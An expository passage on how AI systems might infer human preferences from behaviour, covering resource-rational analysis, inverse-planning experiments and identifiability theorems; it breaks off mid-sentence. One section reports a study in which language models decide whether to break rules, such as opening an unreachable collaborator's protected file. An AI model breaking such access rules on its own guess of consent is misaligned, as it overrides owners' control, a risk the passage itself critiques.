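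The drawback is that the learner has to estimate how much effort thinking takes as well as what people want, and an error in one estimate can easily distort the other. Suppose two people in the sampling example both value the better option at 1. Each sample lowers Ana's utility by 0.05, so she takes one and chooses the better option 70% of the time. Ben finds thinking easier and loses only 0.02 per sample, so he takes five and chooses it 84% of the time. A Boltzmann learner that sets β to 1 for both will conclude that the better option is worth 0.85 more than the other to Ana and 1.64 more to Ben, although their preferences are equally strong. An assistant that allocated help by strength of preference would then favour Ben only because he thinks more easily.

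Adding a cost term doesn't solve this. If the better option were worth twice as much to Ana and each sample also cost her twice as much, she would make exactly the same choices, so her choices reveal only the ratio of value to cost. Response times may show how many samples she took, but that number also depends on the ratio. The learner needs other information, such as a separate measurement of how costly thinking is for Ana, or choices in which it already knows what is at stake.

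It also needs a model that can represent a person's memory and beliefs as products of limited effort. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, point out that the standard model for decisions with incomplete information assumes that people form beliefs rationally. Their alternative makes memory part of the model, so that what a person remembers can be a choice that takes effort. So far the model covers a single decision-maker, and they leave efficient algorithms for fitting it to data to future work.

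### Objections to the approach

A critic can say that a modeller who is free to choose the costs can make any behaviour look optimal. A 30% error rate can be explained by a high cost per sample, and watching the dots for too long by a high value placed on being right. Lieder and Griffiths accept this danger, calling the revision of assumptions in the fifth step "a double-edged sword" because it can make truly irrational behaviour look like a rational response to limits that don't exist. They propose measuring the limits independently, for instance with tests of memory or processing speed. Where that isn't possible, they would judge a model by how well it predicts things it was not built to explain. In the sampling example, a cost of 0.05 that fits one set of choices predicts 84% accuracy when the stakes double, so the model is wrong if accuracy stays at 70%.

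The set $H$ of available strategies is also an assumption, and changing it can change the predictions. The table included only strategies that take a fixed number of samples, but a person could stop as soon as either option has two samples in its favour. This strategy has the same 0.784 accuracy as always taking three samples, but takes only 2.42 on average. At a cost of 0.05 per sample, its value is 0.663, which is higher than the 0.650 from taking a single sample. A modeller who overlooked this strategy would wrongly predict that a resource-rational person takes one sample.

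Vul and colleagues tested how much this affects their conclusion by trying two flexible stopping rules. Averaged over easy and hard decisions, the best number of samples hardly changed, so the general finding that few samples suffice seems safe, though predictions about a particular task are less so. When a computer searches through sequences of basic operations, as in the experiment with bets, researchers don't need to list strategies in advance, but they still have to decide which operations the mind has.

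People's strategies may serve goals other than their own, which is a more basic problem for inferring preferences. The argument that people use good strategies rests partly on evolution, which favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Eating sugar whenever possible may have been an excellent rule when food was scarce. But a machine that sees a dieter eat a third biscuit and explains it as an efficient strategy for storing energy has mistaken what evolution favoured for what the person wants. Learning raises a similar problem because it adapts people to the rewards they received, which may not be what they would want on reflection.

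Lieder and Griffiths can reply that they offer a method for finding out how minds work, and don't claim that minds are resource-rational. That is a good reply in psychology, where a failed prediction leads to a better model. It helps less when an assistant acts on the model in the meantime. They also say the approach has difficulty with some cases, such as people still adapting to a new environment and rare, low-stakes situations. It is especially difficult to apply when the environment or the limits of the mind are unknown. The difficulty with new environments limits the promise of transfer, because people in a new setting may not yet have found the strategy that suits it.

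Suppose that rethinking a habitual route takes effort worth ten minutes, and that the commuter thinks there is a one in ten chance of finding a road that saves five minutes a trip. The expected saving is half a minute per trip, so rethinking is worthwhile only for someone who expects to make more than 20 trips. A learner that assumes people are resource-rational would rightly infer little about a visitor's preferences from a week of trips on road A. But it would treat years of daily trips on A as strong evidence that a commuter likes the road, so it would still misread one who had never thought about the choice.

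### Moral decisions on a budget

The same trade-off can guide how an AI system itself decides. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from contractualism, the view that people with different values should do what they would agree to in a fair negotiation. Working out such an agreement takes a lot of time and resources, so the paper proposes that AI systems approximate it and spend more effort where accuracy matters more.

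Having the people affected meet and negotiate, as in a citizens' assembly, takes the most effort. Simulating the negotiation from a model of what each person wants takes less. Asking what would happen if everybody followed a certain rule takes less still, and applying a rule that people have already agreed on takes the least. Levine and colleagues think that this approach would also help machines to interpret human rules. For example, a town may ban noise after 10 pm because most neighbours would agree to that. If every neighbour has accepted an invitation to a New Year's party and consented to the noise, a system that takes the ban's purpose into account can identify the case for an exception.

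The researchers tested the idea on four language models with 120 easy and 120 hard cases. In the easy cases, following the rule and simulating a negotiation led to the same answer. In the hard ones, everybody would gain if the AI broke a rule. In one case, an agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody could reach. The researchers told each model either to just answer, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

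Rules used little text and did well on the easy cases but badly on the hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always right but used the most text. When the model could choose between them, its text use and accuracy fell between those of the two methods, and having the choice seemed to help the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, most. Models that answered directly used very little text and were fairly accurate, though noticeably worse on the hard cases.

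The near-perfect score for negotiation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers wrote the cases and decided the right answers. For the hard cases, they defined the right answer as the one that an ideal negotiation would reach. The experiment shows that the models could carry out the method when told to, and could often identify when it was worth the effort. It provides little evidence about cases in which a model wrongly believes that the owner of the file would agree. An agent must predict what the owner wants in order to simulate the owner's side of a negotiation, and an agent that gets this wrong will find a justification for breaking the rule.

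## Experiments on how people infer each other's goals

People, like AI systems that learn from them, can't see another person's wishes or beliefs and have to infer them from actions. For example, an onlooker who sees a neighbour leave her house, stop at the corner and turn back might conclude that she has forgotten something. Psychologists have two main accounts of how people make these inferences. In the first, people have a rough theory of how wants and beliefs produce actions, and use it to reason backwards from the action. In the second, they use simple cues, for example by assuming that people want whatever they are moving towards. Both accounts describe the observer's reasoning, so either could be correct whether or not the neighbour herself thinks rationally.

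### Inverse planning step by step

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned the first account into a computation:

1. List the goals that the agent (whoever is acting) might have, with a prior probability for each.
2. For each goal, work out the cheapest way to reach it from every position.
3. Use the Boltzmann formula to calculate how probable the observed steps would be if the agent had that goal.
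4. Multiply this probability by the goal's prior, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. To predict the agent's next move, make a prediction for each goal and average them, giving more weight to the more probable goals.

In a hypothetical example, a wall with a gap stands between an agent and two goals, A and B. Each step reduces the agent's reward by 1, β is 1, and both goals are equally likely at first.

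| Goal | Steps going round the wall | Steps going through the gap | Probability of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 88% |
| B | 13 | 10 | 5% |

If the wall has a gap and the agent still goes round, the odds are about 19 to 1 that it wants A. If the wall has no gap, every agent has to go round, so the same movement leaves the odds even. The conclusion therefore depends on what else the agent could have done.

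Now suppose the agent turns towards B after going round the wall, and that this turn adds three steps for an agent that wants A and saves three for one that wants B. The two pieces of evidence nearly cancel, so an observer who assumes that goals never change puts the probability of B at 52%. An observer who allows a one-in-four chance that the agent changed its mind at the wall puts it at 88%, and one who considers only the last turn puts it at 95%. An experimenter can find out which of these observers people resemble by showing them such paths and asking how likely B is to be the goal.

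### Three experiments with mazes

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum showed people a dot moving through a simple maze and told them it was an intelligent alien. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 clips that stopped partway and rated how likely each of three marked goals was. In the second, 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien complete up to four trips and predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

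The researchers compared the average ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a motion cue, the rule that the agent probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives each model's correlation with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Planning, goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
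| Planning, possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Motion cue | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the motion cue did almost as well as the best planning model and better than the other two. All four models made similar predictions for most clips. The motion cue fell behind the best planning model mainly in a few clips where the alien had gone round a wall with a gap and then made a move that suited A and B equally well. People still rated A nearly twice as likely as B because of the earlier detour, while the motion cue predicted about equal ratings.

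The third experiment separated the models more clearly. If a colleague passes the same corner shop on her way home from the office, the dentist and the gym, even when it is out of her way, you would expect her to pass it again when she starts from somewhere new. People made this kind of prediction, and were more confident when the detour was longer or when they had seen it from several starting points. Only the planning model that allowed for a stop along the way could match their predictions. But the motion cue was a weak comparison, because it doesn't naturally carry a goal over from one trip to the next. Baker and colleagues had to extend it before it could make any predictions here.

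The motion cue also contained some planning. Baker and colleagues built it from their changing-goal model by letting the agent pick a new goal after every step, so its score for the last move still depended on walls and route lengths. The cue performed only slightly worse than inverse planning in the first two experiments. This result is therefore good evidence that people remember the earlier path, but weaker evidence that they reason about how the agent would plan. No single version of inverse planning performed best in all three experiments. A researcher who can choose a new assumption about goals for each task has some of the same freedom that critics of resource-rational analysis object to.

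### False beliefs at the food trucks

The alien in the mazes could see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) added agents who could be wrong about the world. In one scene, a student leaves his office for lunch on a campus where three food trucks share two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

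The 16 participants judged that the student most wanted Mexican food and had expected to find the Mexican truck round the corner. No Mexican truck appears in the scene, so a rule that people want what they walk towards would not identify this preference. Inverse planning can identify it if the model also represents what the student sees from each position and how this changes his beliefs.

The researchers first tested this model on 73 scenes. In a second experiment with 19 scenes, participants knew which carts a person preferred and had to infer from the person's path where the carts were. In one alternative model, the person always knows where everything is, and in another, walking takes no effort. A third used only motion cues, and the researchers fitted its weights to people's ratings, with 10 weights in the first experiment and 48 in the second.

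| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Location of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Motion cues predicted judgements of belief as well as the full model did. Baker and colleagues point out that most of the cues' predictions fell into two clusters, so the cues distinguished two broad kinds of scene but missed the variation within each. The full model's result for desires has a similar weakness. The 73 scenes belong to seven types, such as those in which the student checks the far spot and comes back. Within a type, the model's predictions about desires barely correlated with people's ratings (0.07), so the overall correlation of 0.91 reflects success on about seven patterns. The within-type correlation for beliefs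 was somewhat higher, at 0.28.

The motion cues did much worse than the planning model on the hidden carts, even though the planning model wasn't designed for that task. This is some evidence that the planning model applies to new kinds of question, whereas the motion cues needed new weights for each experiment. But the researchers dropped five scenes from the first experiment because the agent's behaviour didn't fit the assumption of rationality. The results therefore describe how people interpret rational behaviour, but not the irrational behaviour that a learning machine most needs help interpreting.

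Baker and colleagues' program evaluates every combination of beliefs and desires at once, but they don't claim that people do. An observer could instead start with a guess about the student's beliefs, use it to infer what he wants, and then revise the guess.

### Costs and rewards, from infancy onwards

The model without walking costs did badly because effort is evidence of how much somebody wants a thing. Suppose a child fetches a biscuit from a high shelf, at an effort of 3, when she could have had grapes from the table at an effort of 1. If she chose sensibly, she values the biscuit at least 2 more than the grapes. If the biscuit had been on the table and the grapes on the shelf, the same choice would show only that she values the grapes at most 2 more than the biscuit. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues call this reasoning a naive utility calculus. Ho and Griffiths review experiments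 in which adults, children and infants combined goals with the costs of actions in this way.

Liu and Spelke (2016) cite a 2015 study of children's understanding of costs and rewards, by Jara-Ettinger, Hyowon Gweon and colleagues, as evidence that by the age of five, children explain other people's actions by assuming that those people planned to get the most value. Infants seem to have part of this ability. In experiments by György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues, babies between six and twelve months old expected even simple moving shapes to take an efficient route to a goal. When the babies knew any two of the goal, the action and the obstacles, they could infer the third.

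A baby who only associated a shape with its earlier path would not expect a new path when the obstacles change. But Gergely and Csibra explain these results in terms of goals and surroundings, without beliefs, so their explanation is much simpler than the model of the student and the trucks. Liu (2021) considers it an open question whether infants have a coherent theory that combines what people want, see and can do.

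Researchers have also applied inverse planning to more complicated social judgements. Ullman, Baker and colleagues (2009), in *Help or Hinder*, modelled how people tell from two agents' movements whether one is helping the other up a hill or getting in its way. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* deals with actions that nobody saw, as when an open door suggests that someone left in a hurry. Its model, which reconstructs what the person probably did, matched people's judgements better than a simple cue-based rule.

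### When there are too many plans

Inverse planning can require so much computation that it is hard to believe people do it in a moment. Michael Lopez-Brau and colleagues, for example, modelled how people guess an agent's goal from a single still picture. The model's predictions were close to people's judgements, but the program had to simulate more than 300,000 paths for each possible goal on a grid of 49 squares. Most of those paths never passed through the place where the picture showed the agent.

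In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) got comparable results from ten paths per goal. Their program starts from the agent's position in the picture and traces possible paths backwards, much as graphics software traces light from the camera back to the lamp. The amount of computation one program uses is therefore a poor guide to how hard the inference has to be for a brain.

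A stronger objection comes from tasks in which people's answers differ from those of inverse planning. Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, studied goals that an agent can reach in many ways. Their 47 participants saw part of the path of an agent collecting coloured parts to build something, and rated four products it might be building. The map had several copies of each part, so each product had many possible routes.

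Full inverse planning evaluates every possible plan. If the agent has walked past a convenient blue triangle and picked up a distant one, the model lowers the probability of any product that the agent could have made with a shorter trip by using the nearer triangle. A person has to think of that shorter trip to make the same inference. Nakahashi and Yamada suspected that people consider only a few plans, the ones that the steps so far bring to mind most easily. They built this preference for predictable plans into a second model.

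Over nine tasks, the second model's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings, compared with 0.77 for full inverse planning. The fit of full inverse planning tended to worsen as the agent had more kinds of part left to collect (a correlation of −0.71), while the second model's fit showed no such trend. Nine tasks is a small sample for drawing conclusions about the effect of complexity. The researchers also designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree about the most likely product. The experiment therefore gives good evidence of which model better matches people's judgments when the two disagree, but not of how often they disagree in ordinary life.

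All of these correlations may overstate how well the models fit individual people. Full inverse planning correlated at 0.77 with the participants' average ratings, but on average at only 0.51 with each person's own ratings. Averaging removes much of the variation between observers, and the maze and food-truck experiments also compared their models with averages. A few of Nakahashi and Yamada's participants followed full inverse planning more closely than the alternative, so people may differ in how they judge others, just as they differed in how they bought information about shares.

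### Guessing first and checking afterwards

In the experiments described so far, the researchers had listed a few possible goals, but onlookers in real life must think of the goals themselves. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell an English word. The blocks in a round could spell between 145 and 807 words. Each of the 100 participants watched 8 of the 16 rounds and typed in as many guesses as they liked. A correct guess earned a bonus, which shrank with each other guess the participant made.

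Their model combines cues with inverse planning. Suppose the player has stacked I on N on K. The model generates the guess "pink" with a low-compute process that completes partial words based on which letters tend to go together. The player then puts T on the P. Someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the P, so inverse planning makes that guess much less likely and the model usually drops it. The model repeats this after every move, adding a few guesses and keeping those that best explain the moves so far.

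Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared people's guesses with this hybrid, with exact inverse planning over every possible word, and with the word-completion cues alone. They measured similarity as the overlap between two sets of probabilities divided by their combined extent, so identical sets score 1. This measure is demanding, since a model that puts all its probability on one word scores 0.33 if people split evenly between that word and another.

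| Comparison with people's guesses | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Hybrid of cues and inverse planning | 0.33–0.36 |
| Exact inverse planning | 0.31 |
| Cues alone | 0.30–0.32 |
| Another group of people | 0.44 |

The hybrid fitted best when it kept only two guesses at a time, which recalls Vul and colleagues' argument that one or two samples are often enough. With two guesses, it also reproduced people's mistake of sticking with "atom" or "custom" for too long when the first few moves misleadingly suggested those words.

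The overall differences in similarity are small, and the hybrid still matches people much less closely than two groups of people match each other. The rounds that the researchers called Irrational Alternatives give more direct evidence that people check their guesses. In these rounds, some words, such as "pink" after the T covered the P, fitted the letters on the table but did not explain the player's moves. Both people and the hybrid were considerably more accurate than the cues alone.

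However, the researchers excluded 139 of the 800 sets of answers because the participants only added guesses and never removed any. They had reason to think these people hadn't followed the instructions. But someone who guesses from cues and doesn't check would behave the same way, so the exclusions may have made checking look more common than it is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues calculated that guessing from cues alone is better than checking if each check takes enough effort, but that checking is worthwhile across a wide range of effort levels. The choice between a heuristic and inverse planning is then itself a resource-rational decision, and people may check more carefully when a misjudgement would have serious consequences.

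### What hesitation reveals

Standard inverse planning uses only the agent's actions, but people also notice how long the agent took. Ho and Griffiths cite a 2021 study by Gates and colleagues in which people inferred others' preferences from both the choice and the time taken to make it.

The sampling model of decisions shows why the time a decision takes is informative. Suppose a diner repeatedly imagines eating soup or salad, and stops as soon as two imagined meals favour the same dish. If she strongly prefers soup, each imagined meal favours soup with probability 0.9. If she only slightly prefers it, the probability is 0.6.

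| What the observer knows | Probability if preference is strong | Probability if preference is weak | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| She chose soup | 0.97 | 0.65 | 1.5 to 1 for strong |
| She chose soup after two samples | 0.81 | 0.36 | 2.3 to 1 for strong |
| She chose soup after three samples | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.8 to 1 for weak |

The choice alone is slight evidence of a strong preference. A quick choice is stronger evidence, while a slow one suggests a weak preference instead. People who use decision time in this way seem to model how others think as well as what they choose. But the simple rule that hesitation means indifference would often lead to the same judgement. An experimenter could distinguish the two by varying the reason for the delay. An observer who models thinking should ignore a pause if the diner was waiting for the waiter, and should expect a careful person to take longer over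 everything. In the earlier example, Ben took longer than Ana only because he found thinking easier.

### Whether the judgements are true

All of these experiments measure how people judge others' goals, but they provide little evidence about whether those judgements are correct. The aliens and the student were shapes on a screen that followed paths the researchers had drawn. Each round of the block game had a right answer, but the researchers had planned those moves too. A model could fit people's judgements just as well if people were systematically wrong about what real people want.

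There is reason to expect some such errors, because an onlooker who assumes that people choose their routes sensibly would misread the habitual commuter just as the Boltzmann learner did. But people can also consider other explanations. Ho and Griffiths cite models of how people reason about others' habits and studies of how they interpret inconsistent planning. To find out whether an onlooker gives habit the right weight, researchers would have to compare the onlooker's inference with what the commuter really wants.

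An assistant built on these human judgements should draw conclusions that most people would find reasonable, which is useful when people have to understand why it did something. But it could still give the habitual commuter a bad recommendation that every onlooker would have agreed with.

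## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

People who watch the same action often agree about the goal behind it, but they could all be wrong. To find out whether watching for longer would help, mathematicians can consider the best case, in which a learner already knows what a person would do in every situation, and work out what follows about what that person wants. If even unlimited data would not single out the true reward function, the reward function is not identifiable, and collecting more data of the same kind won't help.

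### Cake, salad and three explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows how bad the problem is for a learner that makes no assumptions about how people think. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. The learner knows the policy and has to work out both the reward function and the planner.

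Suppose that somebody always picks cake over salad. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Value of cake | Value of salad | Choice | How to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes whatever has the highest value | 1 | 0 | Cake | Offer cake |
| Takes whatever has the lowest value | −1 | 0 | Cake | Offer salad |
| Takes cake out of routine | 0 | 0 | Cake | Either will do |

The planner in the last row ignores values, so it would also pick cake for a person who wants salad. The same construction proves the general theorem. For any policy, some planner produces it whatever the reward function is, so every reward function fits every policy.

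Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling all rewards doesn't change any choices, so a learner doesn't need to know whether it has inferred the original rewards or the doubled ones. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch an optimal person in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the table remains, because a planner can be just as odd in every environment.

Mindermann and Armstrong use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show how bad this could be. If values lie between −1 and 1, an assistant that always serves cake loses 2 whenever the person values cake at −1 and salad at 1. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average, whichever food the person strongly prefers. Without further assumptions, no strategy can guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret, so the assistant can do no better than the coin.

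### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose among explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest, and a person who seeks out what they hate seems contrived. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person. Applying one to the other gives the policy, and this takes very little extra code.
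2. From the policy, a short program can build the creature of routine, whose planner always outputs that policy and whose rewards are all zero. Another short program can build a perfect maximiser, who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever the policy prescribes and 0 for anything else.
3. These odd pairs are therefore only slightly longer than the simplest explanation.

The perfect maximiser never makes a mistake, because its reward function is defined so that everything the person does is what they want. The minimiser is also simple to construct. Negating both the planner and the reward function leaves the policy unchanged, so a person's true reward function and its opposite are about equally simple.

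Critics have a good reply about the creature of routine. Its planner has to contain everything the person would ever do, and the shortest way to write all that down may be to write down what the person wants and how they reason. The sensible explanation would then be the shortest, with the odd ones slightly longer. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of code, so even ten extra bits would make an odd explanation about 1,000 times less probable.

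Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that any description of a person that people would find reasonable contains much more information than the policy alone, because it must also specify how far each choice falls short of the best one. In one of their examples, a 2004 experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable description would have to quantify this bias for each person and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other side. These examples make the conjecture plausible, but a short rule for separating wants from mistakes could still exist.

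Even if the critics are right about the creature of routine, the minimiser is still a problem. Its two minus signs take a few bits of code, but the exact number depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the single character 0 and all others are extremely long, or one that favours the minimiser in the same way. Program lengths in any two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Enough data will outweigh it when rival explanations make different predictions, but these explanations all predict the same behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore assume a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as adding a minus sign take little code, though they note that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

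Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about people's wants or reasoning that observation alone can't supply. One example is "People rarely seek out what they hate", which rules out the minimiser. Boltzmann rationality is another, though it also rules out every systematic bias. They hope that much weaker assumptions will be enough for data to settle the rest. Resource-rational analysis could in theory supply some, but they think this would be extremely difficult in practice.

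### Why the easy version is still hard

Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He considers an AI system that observes what its user says and does, infers the user's preferences, and tries to improve the world according to them. In the version he calls easy, the system has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour, but it is still hard to find a policy better than the one the system is learning from.

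A learner that can predict every move a weak chess player would make can imitate that player perfectly. To play better on the player's behalf, it also has to identify losing the queen as a mistake rather than something the player wanted. It can do this using the rules of chess, which define winning. No such rules exist for a career or a marriage, and even a perfect record of what a person would do doesn't show which choices are mistakes.

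One reply is that people recognise each other's mistakes every day. Mindermann and Armstrong agree, and infer that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity that they did not learn from observation. *preferences as an instinctive stance* develops this idea by comparison with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of how we treat things as rational agents to predict them. We attribute preferences to people to find out what would satisfy them, rather than to predict them. A machine could perhaps learn people's shared assumptions, along with any errors they share, from human judgements like those in the food-truck experiments.

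A learner might also use evidence other than behaviour. Speech doesn't qualify, because speaking is also behaviour, and some planner would make a person say the opposite of what they want. A brain scan might help more, for example by showing that the creature of routine never compares cake with salad. But if a scan showed that the brain assigns cake a higher number than salad and then picks the option with the higher number, one could still call that number a dislike and the person a minimiser. Deciding which brain signals count as wanting requires another normative assumption.

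The most practical reply is that a learner does not have to consider every conceivable planner. Attempts to learn people's biases from data, for instance, may start from a nearly rational planner and adjust it. This makes inference possible, but the person may reason in a way that none of the planners under consideration describes. The theorem about cake then matters less than how wrong a behavioural model can be before it misleads the learner.

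### How much error each model tolerates

In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out when a learner can still infer a person's reward function despite assuming the wrong model of their behaviour. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumed model were correct. The assumed model is robust to the error if this reward function is always equivalent to the true one.

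The proofs use two standards of equivalence between reward functions. The weaker standard requires two functions to have the same optimal policies, while the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Errors tolerated if only the optimal policies matter | Errors tolerated if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any that leave the best action the most likely one | Only a wrong β |
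| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

A learner that assumes optimality treats every action as a best action, so a single kind of mistake is enough to mislead it. Even when the person is optimal, the learner can't recover their full preference ranking. For example, someone who always picks cake from a menu of cake, salad and soup never shows whether they prefer salad to soup.

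The Boltzmann model tolerates much larger errors about the person's behaviour under the weaker standard. In every situation, the person's most likely action must be the one with the highest long-run value, and if several actions tie for best, they must be equally likely. The other probabilities can be almost anything. The proof also requires the person to take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most sensible algorithms to work without this, by treating an action that never appears in the data as merely rare.

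The habitual commuter takes road A however much the scenery is worth, so the learner always recommends A. If the scenery is worth 10, A is the best road and the recommendation is right. If the scenery is worth nothing, B is best, so the condition that the best road is also the most likely choice fails and the recommendation is wrong.

A weaker habit can satisfy the condition. Suppose that the scenery is worth nothing, and that the commuter takes B on six days out of ten but drifts onto A on the other four. B is both the best and the most likely choice, so the learner correctly recommends it. But with β at 0.5, the learner infers from the trips on A that the routes differ only slightly in value, and therefore that the scenery is worth about 4.2 minutes. It will later wrongly recommend a scenic road that takes three minutes longer than the plain one. Skalse and Abate's guarantee covers only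 the environment in which the learner observed the person. They show that none of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies once the environment's dynamics change, even if the model of the person is correct.

To see why the stricter standard tolerates so little, suppose three roads are worth 10, 5 and 0 to somebody. Always taking the road worth 5 is as good as tossing a fair coin between the other two. A learner that infers values of 10, 8 and 0 ranks the roads correctly but wrongly prefers the middle road to the coin toss. A learner with the wrong β might infer 20, 10 and 0, which doubles every difference and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. The standard tolerates this error only for one person at a time, because comparing the strength of Ana's and Ben's preferences would still go wrong.

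### When a model is nearly right

The standard models also include assumptions about the discount factor and how the environment works. Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that an error in either can give the learner the wrong optimal policies. But their proof required exact equality, and they presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct conclusions.

Skalse and Abate (2024) tested this in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* by measuring how far apart two reward functions are. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because doubling a reward function can take it far from the original without changing how it ranks policies, while a reward function with tiny values is close to its negative, which reverses the ranking. Their measure first removes differences that don't affect how policies are ranked, then rescales both functions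 to the same size. The resulting distance is at most 1, and it is 0 if the rankings are identical.

They found that any error in the discount factor, however small, can leave the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance they call very large. The same is true of errors about the environment.

Suppose, for example, that a person doesn't care whether they enter a certain building, and that a learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward one step later counts for 90% as much. A reward function that gives +900 for entering the building and −1,000 for leaving it a step later fits this person perfectly, because the delayed penalty counts for exactly −900. If the true discount factor is 0.91, the penalty counts for −910, so an assistant that uses this reward function with the correct factor will keep the person out of the building to avoid a net loss of 10. A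 reward function with the signs reversed fits just as well, but it will lead the assistant to steer the person inside. Larger rewards and penalties can make the error arbitrarily large, however close the two discount factors are.

Errors about the environment work the same way. A prize of 9,000 if an event happens and a charge of 1,000 if it doesn't will cancel out on average only if the event has a probability of exactly 10%.

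Few engineers would accept a reward function that assigns such strange rewards. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting which reward functions the learner considers may avoid some of these results. But the restriction has to keep the true reward function while excluding the misleading ones, and they don't think this will be easy. Getting the discount factor exactly right isn't realistic either, since published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely.

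Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed behaviour itself. In any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function, including the Boltzmann model and maximum causal entropy, nearly opposite reward functions can produce nearly identical policies. For example, if β is 1, a person who values tea 0.001 more than coffee chooses tea 50.025% of the time, while a person who values coffee 0.001 more chooses tea 49.975% of the time. Telling these two people apart would take an unrealistically large sample of their choices.

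The mistake hardly matters in this example, because serving the wrong drink loses only 0.001. Skalse and Abate's distance does not depend on the size of the stakes, which makes the theorem sound more alarming than it is for people with weak preferences. But a person who cares a great deal and finds the options very hard to compare could make the same near-even choices, and an assistant that treats them as indifferent could do real harm.

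### When better models do help

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Their learner picks the reward parameters that make the observed actions most probable. They measured the error in its behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model gives every action its true probability and grows as the model assigns too little probability to actions the person takes.

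They first proved a negative result. In any problem where people choose from a continuous range of actions, and for any set of data, one can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by as little as you like in every situation. The learner's squared error about this person is more than half the largest possible, even though the data contain only the actions this person was most likely to take.

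For example, suppose somebody sets a dial anywhere between 0 and 1, and a hidden number describes which end they like. They behave as the model assumes, except that if they strongly like the low end, they are a billion times more drawn to a tiny range of settings around 0.9 than the model assumes. A learner that sees a setting of 0.9 will conclude that they like the high end. The range can be so narrow that the model is still almost perfect overall. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the model's error has to fall on exactly the actions that appear in the data.

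Their good news is a bound on the average error:

$$E\big[\|\tilde{\theta}-\theta^*\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

Here $\tilde{\theta}$ stands for the inferred reward parameters, $\theta^*$ for the true ones, and $D$ for the average KL divergence over the situations the person encounters. The constant $c$ reflects how strongly behaviour depends on the reward parameters. Halving the divergence halves the bound on the squared error, so halving the bound on the error itself requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

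The bound assumes that a single set of reward parameters fits the data best under the true model of the person. It also assumes a condition called strong log-concavity, which Hong and colleagues illustrate with ice cream flavours. If somebody already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding should never make them switch to vanilla. They consider this natural for many kinds of behaviour, but give a simple navigation problem in which it fails.

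It also fails for the habitual commuter, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the reward parameters. The constant $c$ would have to be zero, which means dividing by zero, so the theorem gives no bound in the case where the learner most needs one.

Hong and colleagues also derived bounds for particular biases. If the person's discount factor is $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde{\gamma}$, the divergence is at most

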